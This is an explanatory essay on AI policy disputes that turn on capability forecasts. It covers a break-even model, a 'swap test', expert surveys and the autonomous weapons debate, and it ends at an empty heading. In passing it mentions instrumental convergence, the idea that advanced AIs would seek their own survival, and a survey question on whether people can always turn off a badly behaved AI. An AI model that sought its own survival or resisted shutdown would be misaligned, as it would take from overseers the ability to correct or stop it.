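# Resolving AI policy disputes that rest on disagreements about capability forecasts

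## When is a policy dispute really about a capability forecast?

A capability forecast is a prediction of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, ideally with a probability and a date. Governments now write rules for systems that nobody has built yet, so most arguments for or against these rules depend on such a forecast, even when nobody states it. The lawyers, economists, engineers and officials involved usually say they disagree about law, cost or principle. Sometimes they do, but sometimes they agree on all three and differ only in what they expect AI systems to be able to do. The distinction matters because evidence can narrow a disagreement about capabilities, while a disagreement about principle calls for bargaining or a vote.

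*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that US Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. A lawyer and an engineer might argue over a stricter rule that requires developers to get a licence before releasing any large model. The lawyer objects that a licensing office would take a year over each application, that small firms cannot wait that long, and that courts already compensate people injured by defective products. The engineer answers that governments license pilots without waiting for a crash, and that nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies. The lawyer asks which injury the licence would have prevented, and the engineer replies that a licence will be useless after the injury has happened.

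Neither the lawyer nor the engineer has said what they expect a model to be able to do in two years, or in ten, so a listener can't tell why they disagree. The lawyer may have a better search engine in mind and the engineer a system that can run a laboratory, in which case both could be reasoning well. Or they could have the same system in mind and disagree about everything else.

### Four sources of disagreement

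At least four questions could divide the lawyer and the engineer:

1. Capability: what will AI systems be able to do, and by when?
2. Consequences: if they can do it, what will follow?
3. Policy effect: how much would this particular rule change what follows?
4. Values: which outcomes matter most, and who has to prove their case before the state acts?

People who accept the same data can still disagree about what AI "can do". In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, a talk from May 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner described two readings of a single chart. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that the length of the tasks AI could complete, measured in human working time, was doubling about every seven months. Some people extended the curve to month-long tasks by 2030. Others pointed out that the curve counts a task as completed at a 50% success rate, that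 the same chart at 90% or 99% looks much less impressive, and that the tasks are isolated software and reasoning problems. A useful capability forecast therefore has to specify a level of reliability and a setting as well as a date.

Consequences raise the matter of diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, which can lag far behind what the technology is able to do. The founder of AI Soup, a project that convenes discussions on AI policy, sets two forecasts side by side in the essay *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*. In October 2023 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the sun's entire energy output. Two months earlier the economist Tyler Cowen had guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth. The essay treats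 these as rival pictures of the future, and they certainly suggest different policies. But Christiano was forecasting a capability and Cowen an economic effect, so some of the gap may lie in diffusion. (Researchers who separated the two among economists found more disagreement about effects than about the pace of AI progress.)

The burden of proof is also a question of values, but a position on it can depend on a forecast. The same essay quotes a dispute over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill of 2024. The writer Scott Alexander defended acting before any harm occurs, and compared the opposite view to rejecting nuclear safety because no plant had melted down yet. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the precedent of regulating a technology over "almost entirely speculative risks". He also wrote that he had never heard a persuasive argument that waiting for empirical evidence would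 mean acting too late. Whether clear warnings will come before a disaster is an empirical question, and an answer might change his mind about waiting. It is less likely to change his worry about precedent, which also concerns how governments will treat other technologies.

### A break-even example

Some invented numbers help to separate these sources. Suppose the licensing rule costs society 1 unit. The capability that worries the engineer arrives with probability *p*. If it does arrive, the rule averts a loss of 100 units with probability *q*. The rule then pays for itself when

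*p* × *q* × 100 > 1.

Here *p* is the capability forecast. The other probability, *q*, combines consequences with policy effect. A *q* of 0.1 could mean a 20% chance that the loss follows if nobody acts, multiplied by a 50% chance that the licence prevents it. The 1 and the 100 are value judgements about how bad the loss is compared with late products and excluded firms.

| Invented case | Lawyer | Engineer | After they exchange *p* |
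|---|---|---|---|
| Only *p* differs | *p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.1; benefit 0.5; opposes | *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.1; benefit 6; supports | Lawyer 6, supports; engineer 0.5, opposes |
| Only *q* differs | *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.005; benefit 0.25; opposes | *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.1; benefit 5; supports | No change |
| Both differ | *p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.005; benefit 0.025; opposes | *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.1; benefit 6; supports | Lawyer 0.3, still opposes; engineer 0.5, now opposes |

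When only *p* differs, the dispute is entirely about the capability forecast, and exchanging forecasts reverses both positions. People disagree about the rule because their forecasts fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, which is *p* = 0.1 when *q* is 0.1. The size of the gap between forecasts matters much less. People with forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 disagree a good deal about AI, but they calculate benefits of 2 and 6, so both support the rule.

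When only *q* differs, no capability forecast will resolve the dispute. With a *q* of 0.005, even certainty that the capability will arrive yields a benefit of only 0.5, so the lawyer opposes the licence whatever the engineer proves about AI progress. The reason for the low *q* still matters. The lawyer may think the loss very unlikely (1%, with a licence that works half the time), or may share the engineer's 20% but think the licence has only a 2.5% chance of preventing the loss. In the second case, the lawyer might support a better rule.

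The two sides probably often disagree both about how likely a capability is and about whether it would justify the rule. If new evidence persuades them both that the capability is unlikely, they agree to drop the rule, but if it persuades them both that the capability is likely, they still disagree about the rule.

The engineer and the lawyer can have the same dispute because their values differ, even if they agree on *p* and *q*. Suppose both hold *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1, but the lawyer believes that the state should restrict a product only when the expected benefit is ten times the cost. The expected benefit is 6, so the engineer supports the rule and the lawyer opposes it.

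### The swap test

The last column of the table applies a swap test (shorthand, not an established term). The test is to ask each side whether its view of the policy would change if it held the other side's forecast and kept all its other beliefs. If both views reverse, the two sides are divided by the forecast. If neither changes, the argument belongs under consequences, policy effect or values. In the lopsided case, only the engineer's view changes, so the capability forecast is a crux (a question whose answer would change someone's view on the matter in dispute) for the engineer but not for the lawyer.

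Some people have more or less run this test on themselves. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause frontier model development indefinitely until it is safe, wrote in *Enough about AI timelines* that most updates to timeline forecasts don't affect the decisions of someone with a strong intervention, but conceded that other proposals are less robust. In the example's terms, this person is well above break-even at every date under discussion. That seems right for someone who already expects dangerous systems and is arguing about which year. It is less clear what the same person would do with a forecast of no such systems for many decades.

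### Do beliefs or values divide people in practice?

The suspicion that policy disputes are mostly disputes about prediction long predates the AI debate. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, Friedman (1966) suggested that disinterested citizens differ over economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences, and much less because they hold different basic values. His example was the minimum wage. Both sides want workers to earn a living wage, but supporters predict that a legal minimum will raise pay without a matching loss of jobs, while opponents predict that the lost jobs will outweigh the gains. Friedman added that his judgement was itself an empirical claim that evidence could overturn.

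Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested this by surveying 65 labour economists and 69 public-finance economists at leading US universities. They asked about policy opinions, estimates of relevant economic quantities, and values such as attitudes to redistribution. Among the labour economists, policy opinions had a median correlation of 0.53 with values and 0.18 with estimates. Among the public-finance economists, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.13. On the minimum wage, which was Friedman's own example, labour economists' estimates of how many teenage jobs an increase would eliminate accounted for 2.5% of the variation in their support for it, while their values accounted for about half.

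This seriously weakens the idea that better forecasts resolve policy disputes, but does not refute it. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledged that respondents may have interpreted the questions differently, which would reduce any measured link. A few estimates were linked to policy views. For example, economists who expected state funding of schools to raise test scores were more likely to favour it. Expectations about AI also vary far more than most estimates in labour economics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Differences that large could influence policy opinions much more.

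The most direct evidence about AI itself comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025). They used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, paired optimists with pessimists, and sorted each pair's disagreements into facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. They counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain after the others were resolved. On existential risk, causal beliefs made up 40% of roots, forecasts 26% and values 11%. On jobs, forecasts made up 48%, causal beliefs 38% and values 7%. On AI companionship, causal beliefs made up 42% and forecasts 11%. Guests argued more about values and what counts as human connection on that topic, but the sample was too small for the increase to be statistically significant.

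Beliefs outweigh values in all three debates, most narrowly on companionship, which favours Friedman. But this doesn't show that *capability* forecasts outweigh values. A "forecast" in this scheme is any claim about what will be true, so the share that concerns capability can only be smaller, and the guests were discussing risks, not particular rules. In one of the worked pairs, LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree partly about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, so swapping forecasts might well change their positions. In another, swapping views of the technology would hardly affect OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, because both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread, whether displacement will correct itself, and what society owes the people who lose from a change that is good on average.

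### Where the swap test misleads

People may not know their own reasons. An engineer can sincerely promise to drop the licence if progress slows, and then discover another reason to keep it. Koçak and colleagues analysed only the reasoning that speakers expressed, which may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinions. The speakers also left 42.5% of the value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them.

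People may also pick forecasts to suit policies they already favour. Friedman warned that experts are as tempted to do this as laymen. Fuchs and colleagues found that economists' values correlated with their supposedly technical estimates, weakly but more often than chance would produce, and could not tell which influenced the other. Field's survey of 111 AI experts leaves the same question open. Those who wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon leaned towards agreeing that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI (3.4 on a five-point scale), while those who wanted nobody ever to build AGI disagreed (1.8). The belief may have produced the preference, but if the preference came first, changing the belief would have no lasting effect.

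One precaution is to write down the forecasts before anyone brings up the policy. Fuchs and colleagues randomly gave half of their labour economists the technical questions first. The order made no significant difference to average answers except on one question, where support for higher welfare benefits fell. This is weak evidence that the precaution matters, but writing the forecasts down first takes almost no effort.

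People may also appear to disagree about forecasts because they define AGI differently. Field defined it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom the founder of AI Soup quotes, meant a general system able to automate most economically valuable tasks, and expected progress towards it to take decades. Altman named AGI as something he was excited about for 2025 but did not define it. Someone who expects Field's AGI within five years and someone who rules out Narayanan and Kapoor's for twenty may have forecasts that are compatible.

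Forecasters guard against this by fixing in advance the criteria that will resolve a question, meaning settle it as true or false. "Will we have AGI by 2030?" can't be resolved without agreement on what counts as AGI. A question that avoids this problem is "Will any AI system complete 90% of this list of month-long software projects, without human help, by the end of 2030?"

### Three methods

There are three main ways to work on a forecast that looks like a crux. Adversarial collaboration is a joint study in which people who disagree try to find or test what divides them, under rules both sides accept. Crux-mapping means setting out the sub-questions on which a disagreement depends and judging how much each contributes to it. Forecasting researchers have devised formal measures of that contribution. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another happens.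 Such exercises often recruit both AI specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

Conditional forecasts can help estimate *q* as well as *p*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends structuring forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios, so that policymakers will make more use of them. The lawyer and the engineer could ask for two forecasts of how likely the loss is if the capability arrives, one without a licence and one with it. If the answers are 20% without and 10% with, the difference is the *q* of 0.1 in the invented example, and they can argue about that number directly.

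## Do lawyers, economists and engineers forecast AI differently?

The most careful comparison so far gives little support to the idea that economists and engineers forecast AI differently because of their jobs, and it hardly covers lawyers. According to this common explanation, engineers expect a lot from AI systems because they build them, economists remember how slowly earlier technologies raised productivity, and lawyers wait for proof.

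### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, which covered 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry staff, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, many of them at think tanks. Most of the economists and just over half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry staff work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

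Each round has five or six questions. Panellists forecast either the probability of an event or a quantity, such as the share of US working hours in which people will use generative AI. For quantities, they give a middle estimate plus a lower and an upper one. The organisers fix the resolution criteria in advance. They pay experts $2,000 for a full year and add prizes for accuracy, so panellists have a reason to report what they believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

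Murphy and colleagues then compared the four professional groups in pairs, using the 68 forecasts where a higher number clearly meant either more or less AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess may also be due to chance, because the same people answered many related questions, so chance differences come in clusters. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the professions as groups predict similar futures, and that their data don't support the popular picture of sceptical economists and optimistic AI employees.

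They also warn that differences are hard to detect in groups this small. On a rough calculation, groups of about 70 would usually be large enough to detect a gap as wide as the one between experts and the public, who expected AI to assist with 18% and 10% of US working hours in 2030, respectively. They would usually be too small to detect a gap half as wide on any single question. But if economists had differed from all three other groups by even that smaller amount on every question, the number of significant differences should have been closer to 60 than 32. Two of the professions could still differ modestly.

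Individual experts differ far more than professions do. Two economists picked at random will probably be further apart than the average economist and the average computer scientist. Disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. In 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. The forecasts of 0.05 and 0.6 that the break-even example assigns to a lawyer and an engineer could just as well have come from two engineers.

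*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) also reports that the median academic economist and the median AI company employee both expect substantial advances in AI capability by 2030.

The main worry about LEAP is who agreed to take part. The organisers identified 1,640 industry professionals and 57 joined, compared with 96 of 881 policy researchers. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of the invited and 28% of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these imbalances, and the main results barely changed. But economists and engineers who find AI forecasting silly are unlikely to spend 44 minutes a month on it, and reweighting can't recover the views of people who declined for that reason.

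### A misreported question, and newer timelines

In a widely quoted result, the first version of the LEAP paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030 and a 28% chance of a "slow" one. Readers pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

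This makes the 23% hard to interpret. An expert could answer 23% because they give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect the whole panel to recognise it, or because they are certain that progress will be moderate and expect 23% of the panel to exaggerate. The organisers asked about the panel's votes because anyone can count those in 2030, whereas an opinion about which loosely described future came true can't be scored. They accepted the criticism and corrected the text, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". But the correction can't fix the answers already given, since at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question and others probably did too. The comparison between professions still holds, because this was one question out of 18.

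*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's newer timelines, collected in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's middle estimate was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their middle estimate was 2047. The outcome again depends on the panel's opinion, but this time the question asked for the probability that a majority would agree, so the answers are at least probabilities.

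A narrower question was when AI will complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with an 80% success rate. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute pools all the experts, so these figures don't include separate dates for economists or engineers.

### The missing lawyers

LEAP has no separate group for lawyers. Murphy and colleagues count staff of the Institute for Law & AI in its policy group, alongside analysts from organisations such as Brookings and RAND. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. Field sorted respondents into academics, industry professionals and AI safety researchers. None of these groupings can show whether practising lawyers, judges or law professors expect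 less of AI than engineers do.

That is a serious gap, since lawyers draft and judges interpret much of AI policy. Lawyers at an AI think tank are a poor substitute, because they already think AI is important enough to build a career on. The gap would not be difficult to fill. Members of the public answer LEAP's questions without technical training, so the organisers could send the same questions to a few hundred lawyers and judges. Until someone runs a survey like this, any claim about whether lawyers underestimate AI is a guess.

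### Groups that do differ

Employees of Anthropic, a leading AI lab, expect much more from AI than the US public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed both groups in *The AI expectations gap*. According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees answered mostly identical questions in August 2026. Both groups held similar views of what AI could already do but disagreed about how it would progress.

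| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of own working time AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (people who use it at work) | 26% | 59% |

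Among both the employees and the public, Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in the two groups. So the groups seem to share much the same theory of the labour market but start from different capability forecasts. Exchanging forecasts should matter most in cases like this, although the finding concerns expected unemployment and not support for any policy.

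Only the last row of the table describes the present. When Anthropic's researchers fed people's answers into an economic model, the median adult's answers implied US growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to that gap, PyTorchKR reports. Researchers could settle part of this disagreement now by timing people at work with and without AI.

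LEAP's finding that industry staff resemble other experts does not contradict these results. Sacher and colleagues surveyed a single leading lab a year later and compared its employees with the public, not with economists or computer scientists. Only about a quarter of LEAP's industry group worked for the five leading companies. Murphy and colleagues also found that their median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the top labs did. Staff at the most advanced companies could well expect more progress than other experts even if the industry as a whole does not.

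Field's survey shows another split, with AI safety researchers on one side and academics and industry professionals on the other. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. On whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, safety researchers averaged 3.6, academics 2.4 and industry professionals 2.3. On whether people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and industry professionals 3.6. These averages are uncertain because only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and at most ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

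There are at least three explanations for why lab employees and safety researchers stand apart, and they have different implications for an outsider.

The simplest explanation for the gap is selection into jobs. Somebody who expects little from AI has no strong reason to join Anthropic, and even less reason to spend a career preventing AI catastrophes. If selection explains the gap, insiders held their forecasts before they took their jobs, and outsiders have no reason to move their own forecasts towards those of insiders.

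Financial interest could also shape forecasts. An AI company's employees gain if investors and customers expect rapid progress, and safety researchers depend on funders who take AI's dangers seriously. This is a reason to prefer forecasts rewarded for accuracy over statements in interviews, though a forecaster with a financial interest can still be right.

If familiarity explains the difference, outsiders should probably move toward the insiders' forecasts, because insiders know something they don't. Field offers some support for this. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AIs with quite different goals would still seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, and the least concerned respondents knew such ideas least well. But worried people also read more about what worries them, so the concern may have come first.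 The safety researchers also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so each side can argue that the other lacks relevant knowledge.

A single survey can't separate these explanations. A company could begin to do so by recording new employees' forecasts on their first day and again a year later. If the forecasts rise only after people arrive, selection can't fully explain the difference, although the rise could come from their new shares and colleagues as well as from what they learn. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from five types of expert, concludes that each type has its own weaknesses and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

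### The same forecast with different standards of evidence

Professions could agree on the forecast and still disagree about when it justifies action. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science with the courts. Courts exclude some evidence that a sensible person would consider, such as rumours about where the defendant was. Scientists likewise give little official weight to a clever argument until it has passed through preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance), replication and peer review. Both move towards the truth more slowly so that people with different starting assumptions can accept their findings.

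The delay can last decades. Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. Cotra still defends the strict norms in general, arguing that looser ones are more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to thoughtful AI rules. When Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, Cotra sympathised with the argument but strongly disagreed with them about the risk itself. People with very different forecasts can therefore largely agree on the standard of evidence.

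People can also share a forecast and disagree about policy. Suppose the lawyer and the engineer both give the dangerous capability a probability of 0.2, and the other numbers from the break-even example stay the same: the licence costs 1, the loss is 100, and the licence has a 0.1 chance of averting the loss if the capability arrives. Whether each of them supports the licence then depends on the rule they use to decide when to act.

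| Rule for acting | Applied to a shared forecast of 0.2 | Position on the licence | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected benefit must exceed the cost | Benefit of 2, cost of 1 | Support | A forecast below 0.1 |
| The capability must be more likely than not | 0.2 is below 0.5 | Oppose | A forecast above 0.5 |
| Replicated tests must show the capability | No such tests yet | Oppose | A test result, whatever the forecast |

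The swap test changes nothing here because the forecasts are the same. Raising the stakes may not help either. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, the engineer would have a hundred times as much reason to support the licence, but someone who insists on "more likely than not" would still oppose it.

The law has more than one rule about probability. In an ordinary civil case, the person suing must show that their version of the facts is more likely than not. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But in negligence cases, courts also consider whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm, and a foreseeable harm can be quite unlikely. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, which is close to the engineer's calculation.

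Foreseeability concerns how likely a harm has to be before someone should guard against it, while a standard of proof concerns how sure a court must be of the facts, which may include that likelihood. A court could find it more likely than not that a factory ran a 5% risk of explosion, and hold the owner negligent for ignoring it. So a lawyer who demands that an AI catastrophe itself be more likely than not has arguably confused the two. A better objection is that nobody can show the risk is 5% rather than 0.05%, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. Better forecasting might answer that objection, but it can do little about a fixed demand that the probability exceed 50%.

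Engineers have strict standards too, but they often put the burden of proof on the claim that something is safe. An engineer who doubts that a bridge will stand does not approve it, while a criminal court that doubts the defendant's guilt acquits. If engineers and lawyers apply these habits to an untested AI model, the same uncertainty about its safety leads the engineer to hold it back and the lawyer to let it go ahead. This is a plausible explanation of why the professions misunderstand each other, but there is little evidence for it. Cotra describes how institutions treat evidence, not how individual lawyers or engineers reason about AI, and many lawyers spend their careers helping clients avoid unlikely disasters.

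Like a forecast, a standard of evidence can be a convenient excuse. One check is to ask what evidence the person would accept, and whether they demand as much before acting on other risks, such as a new drug or a foreign army. Another is to ask whether the evidence could arrive in time. Cotra gives the example of a randomised trial by METR, which suggested that the AI tools of early 2025 slightly slowed experienced programmers down. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI. Someone who would act only on a completed trial would have been relying on a result about tools that programmers had already replaced.

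## In the autonomous weapons debate, did lawyers and roboticists disagree about law or about machines?

They disagreed about both, but not along professional lines. Each profession included prominent supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons, and only some of their positions depended on a forecast of what machines would be able to do. In 2012 and 2013, before most of the recent progress in AI, the main participants wrote down what they expected of machines, so we can ask whether better machines changed anyone's conclusion.

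### What the laws of war require

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. This definition includes weapons without AI, such as landmines and the guns that ships use to shoot down incoming missiles. Other writers reserve the term for more sophisticated weapons, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist yet.

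The argument depends on three legal tests. One of them, distinction, requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, and to spare fighters who are wounded or have surrendered. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a hostile radar and then dives at it. The Harpy can't distinguish a radar that guides anti-aircraft guns from one on top of a school.

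Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Sharkey splits this judgment into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition that does the least damage, and the US military already had software for that. Near a school with 200 children, a better choice of bomb might mean 50 die instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all.

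Precautions are the steps that people planning an attack must take to verify the target and limit harm to civilians, including calling the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, noted in a 2013 report excerpted in the ICRC's casebook that states carry out these reviews themselves and in good faith, without outside inspection.

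### What each side expected of machines

The campaign for a ban grew quickly after Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity* in 2012. *Losing Humanity* called for a treaty against developing, producing or using "fully autonomous weapons", which it said did not yet exist.

Human Rights Watch's case for acting early depended on two capability forecasts. Citing military and robotics experts, it expected robots that could select and attack targets on their own within 20 to 30 years. It also predicted that these robots would fail the legal tests. Telling a frightened civilian from an enemy fighter, it argued, requires understanding a person's intentions, "something a robot could not do". If the weapons were a century away, a ban could wait, and if they could tell civilians from fighters well, much of the legal objection would disappear.

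Human Rights Watch's statement that the weapons would lack "the human qualities necessary to meet the rules" is hard to classify. It could be a forecast that machines will keep making mistakes that a good soldier avoids, or a legal claim that the rules require a human being's judgement. On the legal reading, even a machine that never made a mistake would not satisfy the rules.

Other claims in the same text are about accountability and the decision to go to war, not about what machines can do. Human Rights Watch argued that it would be unfair to punish a commander, programmer or manufacturer for a robot's unlawful killing, and pointless to punish the robot. It also argued that leaders would go to war more readily if their own troops were safe.

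Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, gave more technical reasons for a similar forecast. He argued that robots had sensors that could perhaps detect a human but not much else. Programmers had no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, since the law defines civilians mainly as people who aren't combatants. Robots also had no common sense about what was happening around them. He thought machines might achieve limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but he suspected that matching humans was "computationally intractable". He also made a separate moral claim that using a weapon without a clear chain of accountability "is not a moral option".

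Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research the US Army partly funded, made the opposite long-run forecast. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he argued that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself, doesn't get angry or frightened, and can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. He considered it "ultimately attainable" for robots to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, especially on narrow missions, "but not soon and not easily". If they could, he wrote, there might be a moral imperative to use them, because they would save civilians.

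Arkin and Sharkey agreed on more than their reputations suggest. Both compared robots' compliance with the laws of war to that of human soldiers, not to perfect compliance, and neither thought the robots of 2013 were good enough. Arkin supported Heyns's call for a moratorium. They disagreed about what robots would eventually be able to do, and therefore about whether to pause the technology or prohibit it.

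The lawyers who opposed a ban relied less on forecasts. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, in a passage Sharkey quotes, argued that criminal trials are only one of many ways to enforce the laws of war, and that insisting on them risked blocking machines "that would, if successful, reduce actual harms to civilians". The words "if successful" contain the capability forecast, and the rest is a claim about how law works.

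Michael Schmitt, then a professor at the US Naval War College, replied to Human Rights Watch in 2013 with an argument that hardly depends on a forecast. The law distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. Releasing a robot that can't recognise civilians would be unlawful in a city, but a commander could lawfully send it against tanks in an empty desert. On this view, a ban isn't justified even if the machines perform very poorly.

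### Exchanging the forecasts

The table applies the swap test by giving each participant the other side's forecast.

| Participant | Capability forecast | Legal or moral claim | View after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch (with Harvard's clinic) | Robots will not be able to read intentions or weigh civilian harm | Nobody could fairly answer for a robot's unlawful killing | Probably still for a ban, with a weaker case |
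| Sharkey (roboticist) | Robots may never discriminate as well as soldiers | Killing needs a clear chain of accountability | Probably still for a ban |
| Arkin (roboticist) | Robots can eventually outperform soldiers on narrow missions | If they can, there may be a duty to use them | Would accept a ban |
| Anderson and Waxman (lawyers) | Machines may reduce harm to civilians | Criminal liability is one means of enforcement among many | Lose one argument against a ban |
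| Schmitt (lawyer) | Hardly needed | Unlawful uses do not make a weapon unlawful in itself | Little change |

Most of the last column is inference, but Arkin answered the question himself. Arkin (2015) wrote that he was "not averse to a ban" if the technology could not reduce civilian casualties. But he set a high bar for the evidence. If AI researchers collectively declared the goal unattainable, he would interpret that as a claim that AI in general is unattainable. He had also argued in 2013 that a ban would be unenforceable, comparing it to a pope's 1139 ban on the crossbow, and a more pessimistic forecast about robots would not resolve that objection.

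Sharkey came close to answering this question in a footnote, where he allowed that some "black swan event" could change his scepticism about machines. That would remove his objections about distinction and proportionality but leave the one about accountability. Yet he defended accountability partly because he thought more civilians could die without it. If autonomous weapons turned out to kill far fewer civilians even when nobody could be punished for their errors, he would have to argue that killing without accountability is wrong in itself.

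Human Rights Watch's position is the hardest to classify as a disagreement about law or about machines, because it described protecting civilians as its primary concern. Arkin noticed that it had once presented precision-guided munitions as a moral imperative in urban warfare, and thought this was hard to reconcile with banning robots before anyone knew whether they might protect civilians too. If a machine had reliably spared civilians, the organisation would have had to choose between its main aim and its other objections, and it isn't obvious which it would have chosen.

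The capability forecast was therefore a crux mainly for Arkin. This resembles the lopsided case in the break-even example, where new evidence could persuade only one side to switch.

### Objections that better machines do not remove

The remaining objections, which people often group together as "ethical", are different kinds of claim. The worry that autonomous weapons make war easier to start is a prediction about politicians, and it is as empirical as any forecast about sensors. Better machines probably make the danger worse, since a government that can win without risking its soldiers has less reason to hold back. Historians could look for evidence in how governments have used drones and long-range missiles.

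The accountability problem is partly a gap in the law, which legislators could fill without any engineering. Arkin argued that robots are like other weapons, so a human must always bear responsibility for using them. Human Rights Watch thought it arguably unfair to blame a commander for a target the robot had picked. A state could make commanders or manufacturers liable regardless of what they knew, but this would not satisfy someone who thinks punishment requires personal fault.

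The dignity objection doesn't depend on evidence about machines. In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow conceded that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than critics had acknowledged. He still opposed it there because he thought it failed to respect the humanity of the enemy. This is almost a swap test, since he accepted much of the other side's case and kept his conclusion.

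The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Sharkey and Sparrow helped to found in 2009, declared that a human being must be personally responsible for any decision to use violence in war. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* explains that the group never claimed it could prove this from law, philosophy or science: "We declared a new principle." An engineer therefore can't refute the principle by building a better robot.

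### Lawyers and roboticists on both sides

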